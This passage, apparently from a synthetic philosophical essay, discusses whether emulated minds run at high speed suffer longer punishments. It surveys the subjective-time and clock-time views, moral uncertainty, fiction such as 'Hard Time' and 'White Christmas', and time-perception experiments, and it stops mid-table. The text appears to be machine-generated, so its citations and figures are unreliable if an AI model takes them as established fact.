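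Relativity doesn't settle whether the duration of pain should be measured in subjective time or clock time. A participant in Tomasik's discussion argued that only subjective time gives a definite total, because observers moving at different speeds measure different clock times for the same pain. Mogensen answers that all observers agree on what a clock travelling with the sufferer would show.

### Measuring suffering by the sufferer

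The most developed reply to Mogensen is Kalish's master's thesis in bioethics, *The Subject in Subjective Time*. Kalish asks readers to imagine waking up in an arcade and learning that their whole life so far was a game that lasted a few minutes. In the first of three versions, the machine sped up the player's brain, and the player lived through all the decades of that life. In the second, the player spent a few minutes on an ordinary game. In the third, the machine implanted memories of decades that never happened.

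The sped-up life seems to matter far more to the player than the ordinary game or the implanted memories. Yet measured by clock time it contains no more well-being than the ordinary game, and at the moment of waking it feels exactly like the implanted memories. Kalish cannot give up this intuition about pain, and could not exchange one second of agony for half a second of the same agony stretched over a million subjective years, even though the exchange would halve the suffering on the clock-time view.

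Kalish's explanation starts from two ways of thinking about well-being. On a "container view", well-being matters in itself and people are the containers that hold it. On a "subject view", people matter, and well-being is good because it is good for them. Someone who holds a container view has an easy way to measure a pain, by taking its intensity *E* at each moment and adding it up over clock time *t*:

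total = ∫ *E*(*t*) d*t*

On a subject view, Kalish argues, we should ask how much of the subject the pain happens to. Let *T* stand for how far the subject's mental life has advanced, and *T*′(*t*) for how fast it is advancing at clock time *t*. The sum becomes:

total = ∫ *E*(*t*) *T*′(*t*) d*t*

For an emulation, *T*′ can be the speed factor. With a constant pain of intensity 1, the total is 1 × 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 in case B and 1 × 1,000 × 1 = 1,000 in case C, the same as on the subjective-time view.

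Kalish supports the second formula by comparing experience to a hormone. A faster brain processes a given amount of a hormone in less time, but nobody would say it has processed less. One could reach that conclusion by taking snapshots at regular clock intervals and adding up the hormone visible in each, because molecules linger longer in a slower brain and so appear in more snapshots. This would be a strange way to measure hormones, but the clock-time view measures experience this way, and Kalish asks why experience should be treated differently.

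According to Kalish, Mogensen's main worry about the proposal was that it may identify the wrong subject. The proposal treats a person as a stream of thoughts whose speed can change, but people may have at least as much reason to identify with their feelings. If pain happens to feelings and not to thoughts, it isn't obvious why the speed of thought would matter. This problem is serious for a drug that speeds up only thoughts, but smaller for an emulation, because the computer speeds up thoughts and feelings by the same factor.

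Kalish lists other difficulties, including mental states that don't change at all. If nothing happens in a mind during a constant pain, its mental life doesn't advance, and only a clock can distinguish one second of the pain from two. An emulation avoids this problem too, since its computer has to keep calculating to keep it in pain. But Kalish can only "almost believe" the theory, and the formula doesn't prove that *T*′ belongs in it. A supporter of the clock-time view could agree that well-being matters because people matter and still measure how long it lasts by the clock.

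The subjective-time view has the stronger case for emulations, mainly because of the cases of the two brains and the pauses, but its consequences are hard to accept. If an emulation running a million times faster than a human brain had a headache for one clock day, it would experience 2,738 years of headache. On this view, a doctor with one painkiller would have to give it to the emulation rather than to a human in agony.

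### How bad the pain is and how wrong the act is

Even if we agreed on how to measure pain, we would still have to decide how wrong it is to inflict it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky write that treating people as ends means giving weight to their well-being, and may also mean accepting strict limits on what we do to them, such as a ban on murder. Shulman and Bostrom also distinguish the strength of a being's interests from separate duties we may owe it. Running a digital mind a thousand times faster doesn't necessarily make such duties a thousand times stronger.

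If the right not to be tortured is a strict limit, a torturer violates it in all three cases, and the clock-time view's figure of 0.001 for case B does not excuse the torture. But some violations are more serious than others. Locking up an innocent person for ten years is worse than doing so for a day, so length also matters, and the dispute about how to measure it still applies.

One way to combine these thoughts is to give the wrong a fixed part, for torturing somebody at all, and another part that grows with the length of the pain. As an illustration, let the fixed part be as serious as a year of the pain:

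| | Wrongness on the subjective-time view | Wrongness on the clock-time view |
|---|---|---|
| Case A | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Case B | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 0.001 = 1.001 |
| Case C | 1 + 1,000 = 1,001 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

On the clock-time view, case B is now about half as wrong as case A, although its pain is only a thousandth as bad. Speed matters less as the fixed part gets larger.

A torturer's intent is the same whichever view is correct. Someone who turns the speed up to 1,000 so that the victim will suffer for a thousand years intends a thousand years of suffering. If the clock-time view is true, the extra speed adds no pain, but the torturer is no less cruel, just as a poisoner is no less murderous if the second dose turns out to be sugar. An operator who runs case B instead of case A only because the computer is free overnight intends the same year of pain in both.

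However, intent doesn't always grow with subjective time. The victims in cases A and B experience the same year of torture, but the torturer in case A has to carry on for a year and has hundreds of chances to stop, while the torturer in case B decides only once. The torturer in case A may therefore show more persistent cruelty.

Speed itself can make things worse by increasing domination, meaning unchecked power over another person. A captive at ordinary speed can plead with the captor, and neighbours, police or a court have a year to find out. At 1,000 times that speed, the captive experiences six more weeks of pain while the captor takes an hour to consider a plea. The captive's whole year may be over before anyone outside suspects something. Case B therefore gives the captor more complete power over the victim than case A does, even if the victim's pain is equally bad or less bad.

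Some objections don't depend on duration. Bostrom and Shulman mention that even a program that only appears to suffer might raise concerns about dignity or symbolism if somebody appears to be hurting it on purpose. Running the fake torture a thousand times faster wouldn't make it proportionally more degrading.

### Acting on a 10% credence

Somebody who finds Mogensen persuasive might give the subjective-time view a credence of only 10%, and the clock-time view the other 90%. Suppose that an emulation running at a factor of one million is in pain for an hour by the clock, while a human being is in equally intense pain for an hour. If the human's hour counts as 1, the emulation's counts as 1,000,000 on the subjective-time view and 1 on the clock-time view. Weighting each figure by its credence gives:

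expected badness = (0.1 × 1,000,000) + (0.9 × 1) = 100,000.9

Someone who gives the subjective-time view only a 10% chance of being true should then still treat the emulation's hour as about 100,000 times as bad as the human's. At a chance of one in ten thousand, it would still be about 101 times as bad. At 10%, a 1,000-year sentence served in 8.8 hours would be about as bad as a century of the same suffering at ordinary speed. Doubts about whether emulations can feel don't change much either, since a 50% chance that they can would only halve these figures.

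Many people object to letting small credences decide in this way. Any view, however unlikely, can dominate the calculation if the stakes are high enough, and here anyone can raise them by imagining a faster computer. At a speedup of one billion, a credence of one in a million would make the emulation's hour count as about a thousand times as bad as the human's. A doctor who followed this arithmetic would neglect human patients because of a theory the doctor considered almost certainly false.

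The result also depends on the choice of unit. The calculation assigned the human's hour the same badness on both views. If we instead assign the emulation's hour a badness of 1 on both views, the human's hour counts as 0.000001 on the subjective-time view and 1 on the clock-time view, so its expected badness is about 0.9. The emulation's hour is then only 1.1 times as bad as the human's, with the same credences and the same speed. The human's hour is the more natural unit, because people know ordinary pain at first hand and both views began as accounts of it. But a ratio that can drop from 100,000 to 1.1 when the unit changes is a weak basis for deciding whom to treat first.

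A 10% credence isn't small, so the objection to small credences has less force here. Few people would let a surgeon operate without an anaesthetic if there were a 10% chance that the patient would feel the knife. Some people who have studied related questions have much higher credences. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimated in 2020 that there is a roughly 70% chance that species differ in how they experience time and that these differences matter morally.

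Being cautious also means giving up more in some decisions than in others. A doctor who gives priority to fast emulations takes help away from human patients, but a court that refuses to impose a thousand subjective years gives up very little, because it can still impose an ordinary sentence.

Some choices can be made without deciding how likely either view is to be true. If the subjective length of a sentence is fixed, running the emulation faster makes the suffering no worse on the subjective-time view and less bad on the clock-time view. If the clock length is fixed, running the emulation more slowly makes the suffering no worse on the clock-time view and less bad on the subjective-time view. A state that had decided to hold an emulation for thirty subjective years would therefore have no pain-related reason to run it slowly, although it would have a reason if it wanted more time to discover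 that it had convicted the wrong person.

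## Fictional accounts of accelerated confinement

Television writers imagined sped-up prison sentences well before Roache did. Two American science fiction series broadcast stories about them less than four months apart in 1996, and the best-known version, in the British series *Black Mirror*, followed in 2014. A storyteller has to decide who runs the machine, why they run it and what happens to the prisoner afterwards, whereas a thought experiment can hold everything but the speed fixed.

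### "Hard Time"

"Hard Time" (April 1996), an episode of *Star Trek: Deep Space Nine*, is presumably the *Star Trek* story that Roache mentioned in her own defence. Miles O'Brien, a space station engineer, asks too many questions about technology on the planet Argratha, and the authorities convict him of espionage. He experiences twenty years in a bare cell, then wakes up strapped to a bed and learns that only a few hours have passed.

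Hemenover's *Episode Synopsis* retells the episode scene by scene. An officer called Rinn explains that the Argrathi punish offenders by giving them memories of prison, fitted to each offender's personality, because this is more efficient and effective than maintaining prisons. They call this "correction". They notify the station only after carrying out the sentence, so nobody can object in time.

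Most of the episode concerns the aftermath. O'Brien hides food in a napkin, sleeps on the floor, threatens a barman and nearly hits his daughter. He keeps seeing his cellmate, Ee'char, though he has told everyone he had no cellmate. Eventually he holds a weapon to his chin, and his friend Julian Bashir, the station's doctor, talks him out of it. O'Brien then admits that near the end of the sentence, when the guards had stopped feeding them, he broke Ee'char's neck over some hidden food, half of which Ee'char had been saving for him.

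Rinn's explanation suggests implanted memories, and Jammer's Reviews' *Hard Time* also describes the procedure that way, adding that "torture" would be a better word for it than therapy. But according to Reactor's review *Star Trek* (2014), Bashir examines O'Brien and finds that the Argrathi ran him through a time-compressed simulation of prison. TV Tropes adds that O'Brien could react and make choices in the simulation, so on this account he did live through the twenty years.

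If "a few hours" means three, the speedup was about 58,000-fold. Living neurons can't work that fast, so a real version would have to run an emulation of him and then write the emulation's memories into his brain.

### Remembering years that nobody lived through

It matters morally whether the Argrathi made their prisoner live through the twenty years or only gave him memories of them. If one prisoner lives through twenty years in a simulated cell and another only receives the same memories, they wake up in the same state, and both go on to hoard food, sleep on the floor and think about suicide. But the first has also suffered for twenty years, so living through the sentence is worse than only remembering it, by roughly those twenty years of suffering.

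Kira, the officer who collects O'Brien, tells him that the things he remembers didn't happen, and he answers, "It's real to me." If the memories were implanted, he is wrong about the past, though his present distress is real. Viewers can't tell from his behaviour whether he experienced the events he remembers or was given false memories of them. His distress on the station comes afterwards, and the flashbacks would look the same either way.

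Britt argued in *30 Years Ago, Star Trek Went Full Black Mirror With One Chilling Episode* that the unreality of O'Brien's ordeal makes it much worse. Ee'char never existed, so O'Brien mourns a friend nobody else can remember, among people who assure him that nothing happened. That is a real harm that an ordinary prison wouldn't have caused. But it doesn't make implanted memories worse than a simulation, because Ee'char would be just as unreal in a simulation.

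Another way to test the verdict is to imagine someone who is certain to wake up with O'Brien's memories and can decide only whether to live through the twenty years first. That person seems to have no reason to choose the twenty years. People who would refuse Nozick's machine might reply that a real life is worth more than an illusory one, but they have good lives in mind. If a real friendship is worth more than a remembered one, real hunger is presumably worse than remembered hunger.

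The difference also affects whether O'Brien should feel guilty. He tells Bashir that he would have killed his cellmate even if it had been Bashir in the cell. His guilt makes sense if he chose to attack during the simulation, because the choice was his even though the victim wasn't real. If the Argrathi wrote the memory, they also wrote the choice, and O'Brien is blaming himself for something he never decided. A state that could implant memories this way could make anyone feel guilty of anything. Some of Reactor's readers suspected that the Argrathi had planned the killing, since the guards started feeding O'Brien again the next day.

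Implanting memories might not spare anyone the suffering, though. Twenty years of memories have to be consistent with one another, down to what the prisoner felt on one bad day in the tenth year. If the only way to produce them is to run a mind through the events, somebody has lived through the sentence, even if that was a copy the technicians later deleted.

"White Bear", a 2013 episode of *Black Mirror*, reverses the situation in "Hard Time". Victoria Skillane wakes up with no memory, and strangers hunt her through a town until a jeering crowd reveals that she filmed the murder of a child. The staff of the "justice park" then wipe her memory and repeat the ordeal the next day. Simpson and Lay (2019), in *Black Mirror and Philosophy*, identify the human failing behind the park as a desire for retribution, or legally sanctioned vengeance. Victoria spends every day in terror, so it is hard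 to believe that wiping her memory undoes the harm, as it would if suffering were bad only because people remember it.

### "White Christmas"

"White Christmas" (December 2014) is an episode of *Black Mirror* written by the series' creator, Charlie Brooker. In it, technicians can make a digital copy of a person, called a "cookie", keep it in an egg-shaped device and set how fast it runs.

Greta has a copy made of herself to run her home, since it knows her preferences. The copy refuses to work. Matt Trent, whose job is to train these copies, called cookies, makes it experience six months with nothing to do in a matter of seconds, and it gives in. If the wait took five seconds, the speed factor was about three million. Reactor's review of this episode calls the arrangement effectively slavery and describes Matt as gentle but firm.

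Greta's copy has committed no crime. Matt pressures it only with solitude and empty time, without hitting it or threatening it with pain. Speeding up the copy lets him break its will during a single appointment. At ordinary speed, the same treatment would take six months, and few customers would wait that long.

The other copy is of Joe Potter, who killed his former fiancée's father with a snow globe. The man's young granddaughter, left alone in the house, went out to look for help and froze to death. Joe won't talk, so the police put Matt in a simulated cabin with Joe's copy, which doesn't know it is a copy and believes the two have lived there for five years. Matt coaxes out a confession that the police will use against the real Joe.

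An officer then sets the copy to run at a thousand years a minute and leaves it in the cabin, which has turned into the house where Joe committed the murder. The radio plays Wizzard's "I Wish It Could Be Christmas Every Day" over and over, and whenever the copy smashes the radio, it reappears. A year contains about 525,960 minutes, so:

speed factor = (1,000 × 525,960 minutes) ÷ 1 minute ≈ 526 million

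If the officer left the machine on for a day, or 1,440 minutes, the copy would live through 1.44 million years. It would pass the present age of the human species, roughly 300,000 years, in the first five hours. The song lasts less than five minutes, so the copy would hear it more than 100 million times for every minute that passed at the police station. On the subjective-time view, this is probably the longest punishment in any well-known story, although it lasts only a day on the clock-time view.

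No court imposed the copy's punishment, and it achieves nothing. The police already have their confession, a program in an egg poses no danger to the public, and nobody will hear about the punishment and be deterred. Even a retributivist would have to believe that the copy is guilty and that over a million years is proportionate to justify it. The real Joe will be punished as well, and a reviewer at Doux Reviews (2015) felt horrible for him because he has to suffer twice. Brooker said of Joe's punishment that "he did and he didn't" deserve it.

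Brooker took part of the ending of "White Christmas" from Stephen King's 1981 story "The Jaunt", in which teleportation is instantaneous for the body but feels like an eternity to anyone who stays awake. King's travellers take an anaesthetic to avoid this experience, which the episode's officer deliberately imposes on someone else as he leaves.

### Hells, museums and laboratories

In Iain M. Banks's novel *Surface Detail* (2010), some civilisations punish their dead by uploading their minds and torturing them in virtual Hells. A decades-long simulated war is supposed to settle whether the Hells may continue. Even without a high speed factor, the Hells are terrible because the dead can be kept in them for as long as the machines run.

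One of these species, the Pavuleans, uses the threat of Hell to control how people behave. Two Pavulean academics, Prin and Chay, enter their Hell while still alive to gather evidence about it. Prin escapes and testifies before parliament. Chay remains behind and is tortured for a long time. Her captors then restore some of her sanity and make her an angel who may release one soul a day by killing it.

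Banks's plot raises the question of whether deterrence requires real torture, which Roache's critics didn't discuss. A threat of Hell deters the living only if they believe it, so a government could get the same obedience by lying, without torturing anyone. To justify real torture, it would have to argue that people would discover the lie or that the dead deserve to suffer. The government would also have to publicize the threat, but more people may want to abolish the Hell as they learn about it from someone like Prin.

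The novel also describes the Hells as a business. A businessman called Veppers has gathered about 70% of them on machines under his estate. When it looks like they may become worthless, he secretly arranges for someone to destroy them because he can't get out of the contracts to run them, not because he pities the inmates.

"The Sentence", an August 1996 episode of *The Outer Limits*, is the closest of these stories to Roache's proposal. An inventor, Jack Henson, wants the US government to adopt a virtual prison in which convicts serve a life sentence in a few hours. According to Apple TV's *The Sentence*, he argues that its harshness will stop criminals from offending again and that the short time will cut prison costs. The demonstration goes wrong when his team connects an innocent man, and Henson has to enter the prison to save him. The closing narration, reproduced in Headhunter's Holosuite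 Wiki's *Outer Limits*, says that it's easy to demand retribution until you have suffered the penalty yourself. This is good advice for legislators, but Henson couldn't learn from his experience whether a guilty person would deserve the penalty.

In "Black Museum" (2017), another *Black Mirror* episode, the harm comes from copying a mind rather than speeding it up. Clayton Leigh, a man on death row who may be innocent, signs away the rights to his digital copy so that his family will have money. After his execution, the museum's owner, Rolo Haynes, lets visitors electrocute the copy and take home a souvenir containing a further copy, stuck in a moment of agony. In one year, a thousand souvenirs would produce a thousand years of pain, as much as one copy sped up 1,000 times, but no copy would suffer for longer than a year. Some people may think this is less bad than one victim suffering for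 a thousand years, and others may think it is worse because there are more victims.

Haynes had earlier moved the mind of a woman in a coma into her partner's head and then into a toy monkey that could say only two phrases. TV Obsessive finds this use of cookies more clearly objectionable than those in earlier episodes.

The short story "Lena" (2021), by the British programmer Sam Hughes, who writes as qntm, takes the form of an encyclopedia article about the first working scan of a human brain. Companies and researchers copy the scan freely and put it to work, and the copies together live through billions of subjective years. The article discusses how to keep a copy cooperative in the same flat tone it uses for the scan's file size. Nobody in the story hates the man in the scan or is punishing him; they use him because he is convenient and can't refuse.

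*Black Mirror* returned to cruelty towards digital beings in "Plaything" (April 2025), in which a games journalist becomes convinced that the creatures in a 1990s computer game are alive and kills an acquaintance who has been tormenting them for fun. Britt notes that two recent *Star Trek* series, *Strange New Worlds* and *Starfleet Academy*, have instead used condensed memories to tell tender stories that don't involve prison.

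### Stories as evidence

These stories and their reviews are some evidence about moral intuitions, because they show what writers expected to horrify people and whether it did. But it is hard to tell what in each story people are reacting to. The table uses three hours for "a few hours", five seconds for "seconds" and forty years for a life sentence.

| Story | Time inside | Time outside | Speed factor | What else is wrong |
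|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hard Time" | 20 years | A few hours | 58,000 | He is innocent, starved and guilt-ridden |
| "The Sentence" | A life sentence | A few hours | 117,000 | One prisoner is innocent |
| "White Christmas", Greta's copy | 6 months | Seconds | 3 million | It is innocent, isolated and forced to work |
| "White Christmas", Joe's copy | 1,000 years | 1 minute | 526 million | It is deceived, isolated and tormented with a song |

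None of these stories shows a guilty person who knows what is happening, has company and serves a long sentence in tolerable conditions. We therefore can't infer from the horror they provoke what people would think of the mildest version of Roache's proposal. In *Digital justice*, an article on crime and punishment in *Black Mirror*, Khusyainov (2019) notes that the operators control the whole setting inside the cookie as well as the passage of time.

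An earlier *Star Trek* episode, "The Inner Light", comes closer to showing the effect of length alone. Jean-Luc Picard lives an entire lifetime in a few minutes, which implies a higher speed factor than O'Brien's. But he has a family and a village around him, and Britt treats the story as a sweet parable. Packing decades into minutes evidently doesn't horrify viewers by itself. This is consistent with the subjective-time view, which implies that extra subjective time makes a bad experience worse and a good one better.

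Audiences also don't seem to keep track of the numbers. Doux Reviews describes Joe's copy as living through "a thousand years of misery", although the copy experiences that much in the first minute. If the officer had chosen a hundred years a minute, or a million, the scene would probably have been about as disturbing. Past a certain point, people may think of the sentence only as "unbearably long". If so, their reactions to these stories are a poor guide to whether a million years is a thousand times as bad as a thousand.

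A fairer test would give different groups of readers the same story, changing only the time spent in the cell (one year, a hundred years or a million years). A second version could keep that time fixed and add a cellmate.

The stories are better evidence of how cruelty could become casual. In most of them, the people in charge are not sadists. Rinn is an official who talks about efficiency, Matt is doing his job, and the police officer is finishing work for Christmas. Doux Reviews suggests that the officers act as they do because it takes only a click, and compares them to cyberbullies, who find it easier to be cruel to someone on the other side of a screen. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Mind Crimes* adds that everyone involved can tell themselves that "it's just code", which it compares to excusing cruelty to humans because they are just atoms. One reader of Jammer's Reviews suggests that twenty years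 seems trivial to the Argrathi because it takes them an afternoon, with no guards to pay and no need to look the prisoner in the eye.

These stories are believable, but that shows only that such events could happen, not how likely they are. Real people may be more careful than the characters, as the public alarm over the virtual "fly brain" suggests.

Fiction also settles whether a digital mind can suffer, a question that real officials would have to face. Sci-fi Interfaces observes that viewers of "White Christmas" know Greta's copy can suffer because the episode presents it as a copy of a conscious person with all her experience intact. A real police officer would have only a program's claim that it was suffering, and some philosophers would say it felt nothing. In the episode, "It's just code" is an obvious excuse, but a real officer who said it might be honestly mistaken, or even right.

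The stories are also not evidence that any of this is possible. A factor of 526 million is below Hanson's guess of a billion for the absolute maximum, but it is more than 500 times the speed above which he expects costs to rise faster than speed. Distance would also limit the speed. If the egg is five centimetres across, light takes about a sixth of a nanosecond to cross it, which is nearly a tenth of a second for Joe's copy. The fastest nerve fibres cross a human brain in about a thousandth of a second. In subjective time, signals would therefore take almost a hundred times as long to cross the egg as to cross a brain. Engineers would have to pack the copy into a much smaller space or run it more slowly.

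The psychology is also unreliable, because the writers had other priorities. The cellmate's death in "Hard Time" came from an unused plot about a different character in a Cardassian prison, according to Reactor. O'Brien's trauma then largely disappears from the series, and one reader of Jammer's Reviews complained that he was back to playing darts in the next episode. Ronald D. Moore, who wrote for both series, admitted that the makers of "The Inner Light" had wanted a good hour of television and hadn't thought through how badly the experience would affect Picard. Several viewers also doubted that O'Brien could come back from twenty years as recognisably himself, and thought that about five would have been more plausible. "White Christmas" ends while Joe's copy is still smashing the radio, so Brooker never had to decide what would be left of it after a million years.

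## Experiments on how people and animals experience time

Nobody has sped up a whole mind, but psychologists have studied what makes time seem long or short to people, and biologists have measured how quickly different animals see and react. Their results help in assessing Roache's suggestion that drugs or prison design could make a sentence feel longer. Philosophers have also used these results to explain what felt duration is, and whether a pain that feels longer is worse depends partly on that explanation.

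### When time drags

Many psychologists explain judgements of duration with an internal clock, in which a pacemaker in the brain sends out pulses and an accumulator counts them. If the pacemaker speeds up, more pulses arrive in a second, and the person judges that more than a second has passed. One might expect that person to feel time dragging too.

Droit-Volet and Wearden (2016), in *Passage of Time Judgments Are Not Duration Judgments*, studied 27 people, about half of them students and half around 70 years old. Each carried a smartphone that sent eight alerts a day for five days. At every alert, they estimated the length of three short tones, then held down a button to produce tones of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 seconds. They also rated how fast time was passing compared with the clock, on a seven-point scale.

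Performance on the tones didn't predict how fast time felt in either age group, but mood did. Time felt faster when people were happy and slower when they were sad. The effect was modest: among the students, each extra point of sadness on a seven-point scale went with time feeling 0.23 points slower. Going from no sadness to the top of the scale would therefore make time feel about 1.4 points slower, from "the same rate as the clock" to between "a little slower" and "moderately slower".

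The tones lasted less than two seconds, however, much less than an afternoon that drags. In *The explicit judgment of long durations of several minutes in everyday life* (Droit-Volet, Monceau and colleagues, 2018), people estimated intervals of 2 to 32 minutes, and their awareness of time passing did seem to play a crucial part in their estimates. Felt and judged duration may therefore vary separately over seconds but influence each other over longer periods, which are more relevant to prison.

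People can feel strongly that time is dragging and still judge durations as well as usual. Depressed people may say that a day feels like a year, but Droit-Volet and Wearden cite a meta-analysis in which depressed people judged the length of stimuli about as well as others did. Rethink Priorities describes a 1991 experiment in which people bored by circling numbers said that time passed slowly, but estimated the length of the task about as accurately as people who weren't bored.

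Reports of felt duration are also hard to interpret. Mogensen relays psychologists' complaint that people who say time flew often mean only that they checked a clock and it was later than they thought.

Some philosophers hold that an hour of pain is worse than an equally intense hour of pleasure is good. If felt duration did matter morally, it could explain this puzzling belief. Mogensen points out that pain tends to make time drag and pleasant moods make it go faster, so the hour of pain would feel longer.

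### Accidents and a free-fall test

The most dramatic reports of slowed time come from people who thought they were about to die. *Time slows down during accidents* (Arstila, 2012) quotes the geologist Albert Heim, who collected accounts from climbers who had survived falls. Heim wrote in 1892 that nearly 95% of them described a state in which thought sped up a hundredfold and time "became greatly expanded".

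The psychiatrists Noyes and Kletti later surveyed survivors of various life-threatening dangers and found something similar, though less universal:

| | 1976 survey | 1977 survey |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 85 | 101 |
| Reported that time slowed down | 75% | 72% |
| Reported that their thoughts sped up | 68% | 61% |
| Time slowed, among those who believed death was imminent | 80% of 59 | 78% of 59 |
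| Time slowed, among those who did not | 65% of 26 | 63% of 42 |

One student, whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour, said that a few seconds had seemed like five minutes. Taken literally, that is about a hundredfold slowdown. Arstila finds such figures hard to believe, but takes them as a sign that the experience really changed a great deal.

All these people were describing a memory. Time may have seemed slow during the accident, or the accident may have left such a detailed memory that it seemed long afterwards. The survivors' confidence doesn't help much in deciding between these explanations, because a misleading memory could be just as convincing as an accurate one. Scientific American's *Why Time ‘Slows’ When You’re in Danger* reports a poll of 280 such experiences in which 87% of people believed the slowing really happened at the time and fewer than 3% thought it was an illusion.

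Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman (2007), in *Does Time Really Slow Down during a Frightening Event?*, tested people during the event itself. They reasoned that if time slows down as in a slow-motion film, a frightened person should be able to see things that normally happen too fast. They built a wrist display that alternated between a number and its negative image. At low speeds anyone can read the number, but above a certain speed the images blend into a uniform patch.

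The researchers measured this limit for each of 20 people and set the display slightly too fast for that person to read. They then dropped each person backwards from a tower into a net 31 metres below, a fall that took 2.49 seconds. The results exclude one woman who kept her eyes shut throughout the fall.

Seven of the participants also used a stopwatch to show how long a fall took. After watching somebody else fall, they imagined doing it themselves, and their estimates averaged 2.17 seconds. After their own fall, their estimates averaged 2.96 seconds, 36% longer. If their vision had sped up by the same 36%, participants should have scored about 79% on the display. They scored far lower, no better than people who did the test on the ground. Stetson and colleagues concluded that fear makes an event seem longer only in memory.

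The test doesn't settle what happens in accidents. The participants had chosen to jump and knew about the net, whereas Noyes and Kletti thought that surprise mattered even more than the belief that one was about to die. The 36% increase also came from only seven people, and part of it arose because they had underestimated the fall beforehand. Their second estimate was just 19% longer than the real fall.

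The test also rules out only one kind of slowing. *Slow time perception can be learned* (Buckley, 2014) lists four possible explanations for why time seems to slow in an emergency: the senses might record more detail, the brain might sample more of what they record, it might process those samples faster, or memory might store more. Faster processing could make the world seem slow without making eyesight sharper.

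### The speed of thought

Arstila and the philosopher Ian Phillips both defend a version of this third explanation, in which how long an event feels depends on how fast people think compared with how fast things happen around them. If someone's thoughts speed up while their car skids, they think more before it stops, so the skid feels long. Phillips holds that people are directly aware of this extra mental activity. Arstila thinks they notice it through what they can do, such as shifting their attention or starting new actions unusually often.

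The theory explains why slowed time and racing thoughts so often go together in the accident reports. It also fits the case of a jet pilot in the Vietnam War who, in about three seconds, recalled more than a dozen actions needed to save his aircraft. It is consistent with the free-fall result too, because faster thinking needn't improve eyesight.

Mogensen accepts that this may be what felt duration is, but denies that it makes pain worse. Suppose two people have the same toothache for ten minutes, and one is thinking so fast that the traffic outside seems to move slowly. It is hard to see why thinking faster, in itself, should make that person's toothache worse. Fast thinking could intensify the pain by drawing attention to it or encouraging panic, but then the pain is worse because it is more intense.

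The theory also has trouble comparing different kinds of minds, because it relies on an amount of mental activity and nobody knows what unit to measure that in. Mogensen compares the problem to asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe. The problem matters less for an emulation and the person it was copied from, because both have the same kind of thoughts.

The theory implies that nothing would feel slow to a sped-up prisoner in a virtual cell that speeds up along with the prisoner's thoughts, even at a speed factor of one million. Only a prisoner who could see the outside world would experience the slowing that accident victims describe. Both prisoners would live through the same number of subjective years, so a sentence could contain an enormous amount of subjective time without time ever seeming to pass slowly.

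### Frames of experience

The other theory compares experience to a film. Karl Ernst von Baer proposed in the nineteenth century that consciousness is a series of separate frames, and that we measure time by how quickly they follow one another. In the version developed by the philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme, each frame feels like one unit of time, and an event feels long if it takes up many frames.

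Some evidence suggests that experience comes in separate frames. Spinning wheels can appear to turn backwards on film because each spoke has not quite reached the position that the spoke ahead of it held in the previous frame. Mogensen reports that people can see the same illusion directly, under steady light, as they might if vision also worked in snapshots.

He also describes an experiment by Herzog and colleagues, who showed people a stream of vertical lines with small sideways shifts. Two opposite shifts cancelled each other out if they came within 450 milliseconds of each other. But when there were three shifts, at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, only the first two cancelled, although the second and third were closer together. This is what one would expect if the brain collected information for about 450 milliseconds, produced a result and started again. At least one review finds the evidence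 for frames unpersuasive.

Other researchers connect frames with the alpha rhythm, a wave of electrical activity in the brain that repeats about every 100 milliseconds. That is less than a quarter of Herzog's window, so the two lines of research differ on how long a frame would be.

If alpha cycles are the frames, speeding them up should make events seem longer. Mioni, Shelp and colleagues (2020), in *Modulation of Individual Alpha Frequency with tACS shifts Time Perception*, tried to change their speed with a weak alternating current. They taught 18 people to recognise a circle that stayed on a screen for 600 milliseconds, then asked whether other circles had lasted equally long. Meanwhile, the current ran at each person's own alpha frequency, 2 cycles a second faster, or 2 cycles a second slower.

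Intervals seemed longer with the fast current than with the slow one. The average difference was about two-thirds as large as its usual variation from person to person (an effect size of 0.68). But neither current had a significantly different effect from the one at the person's own frequency, and people's judgements became no more precise. The researchers didn't check afterwards whether the current had changed the rhythm.

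Other experiments have given different results:

- Mokhtarinejad, Tavakoli and Ghaderi (2024), in *Exploring the correlation and causation between alpha oscillations and one-second time perception*, used the same three frequencies on 24 people and added a sham treatment, which Mioni and colleagues lacked. The current had no significant effect on judgements of one second.
- Wiener, Parikh and colleagues (2018), in *An Intrinsic Role of Beta Oscillations in Memory for Time Estimation*, also found no consistent effect of alpha stimulation. But they gave everyone the same frequency, which Mioni and colleagues say would speed up some people's rhythms and slow down others'.

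The largest of these studies, *Individual alpha frequency predicts the sensitivity of time perception* (Morrow, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), measured the natural alpha rhythms of 55 people, without using a current, and asked them to estimate how long a dot stayed on a screen (up to 1.1 seconds). People with faster rhythms gave more consistent estimates (a correlation of −0.30 with the variability of their answers), but not longer ones (a correlation of 0.08).

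This may not count against the frame theory, because someone whose rhythm has always been fast or slow has learned what a second is by that rhythm. Morrow and colleagues also gave everyone at least 144 practice trials with the correct answers, which would help to remove any remaining difference. Changing one person's rhythm is a better test, but the results so far conflict. All these experiments measured judged duration, whereas Merino-Rajme's theory is about felt duration.

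### Whether more frames mean more pain

According to the frame theory, pain feels longer when it takes up more frames. Even if this is right, Mogensen argues against treating each frame of pain as a unit of suffering, so that more frames must be worse. A mind without frames seems possible, and its experience would flow continuously, so we couldn't measure its pain by counting. Treating each unbroken stretch of consciousness as a single frame would have the absurd implication that eight hours of pain is no worse for such a mind than one second.

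He then considers two other reasons why the number of frames might matter. The first is that a mind with more frames might feel peaks of pain that a slower mind would blur together. Some philosophers think that doubling a pain's intensity more than doubles its badness. If badness is the square of intensity, for example, a pain that alternates between 2 and 8 has an average badness of (4 + 64) ÷ 2 = 34, while the same pain blurred into a steady 5 has a badness of 25. But this argument depends on a guess about how the mind averages pain, and it gives no reason to think that a perfectly steady pain gets worse with more frames.

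The second possibility, mentioned earlier, is that there are gaps between the frames in which people feel nothing. If each frame lasts *x* milliseconds and each gap *y* milliseconds, then:

share of time spent in pain = *x* ÷ (*x* + *y*)

Extra frames could fill the gaps until the pain was continuous. The share would then be 1, so the most that the pain could grow is:

greatest possible increase = (*x* + *y*) ÷ *x* = 1 + *y*/*x*

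If frames and gaps both normally last 50 milliseconds, the limit is 1 + 50/50 = 2. The pain can become twice as bad and no worse:

| Frames per second | Gap between frames | Time in pain per second | Badness compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|
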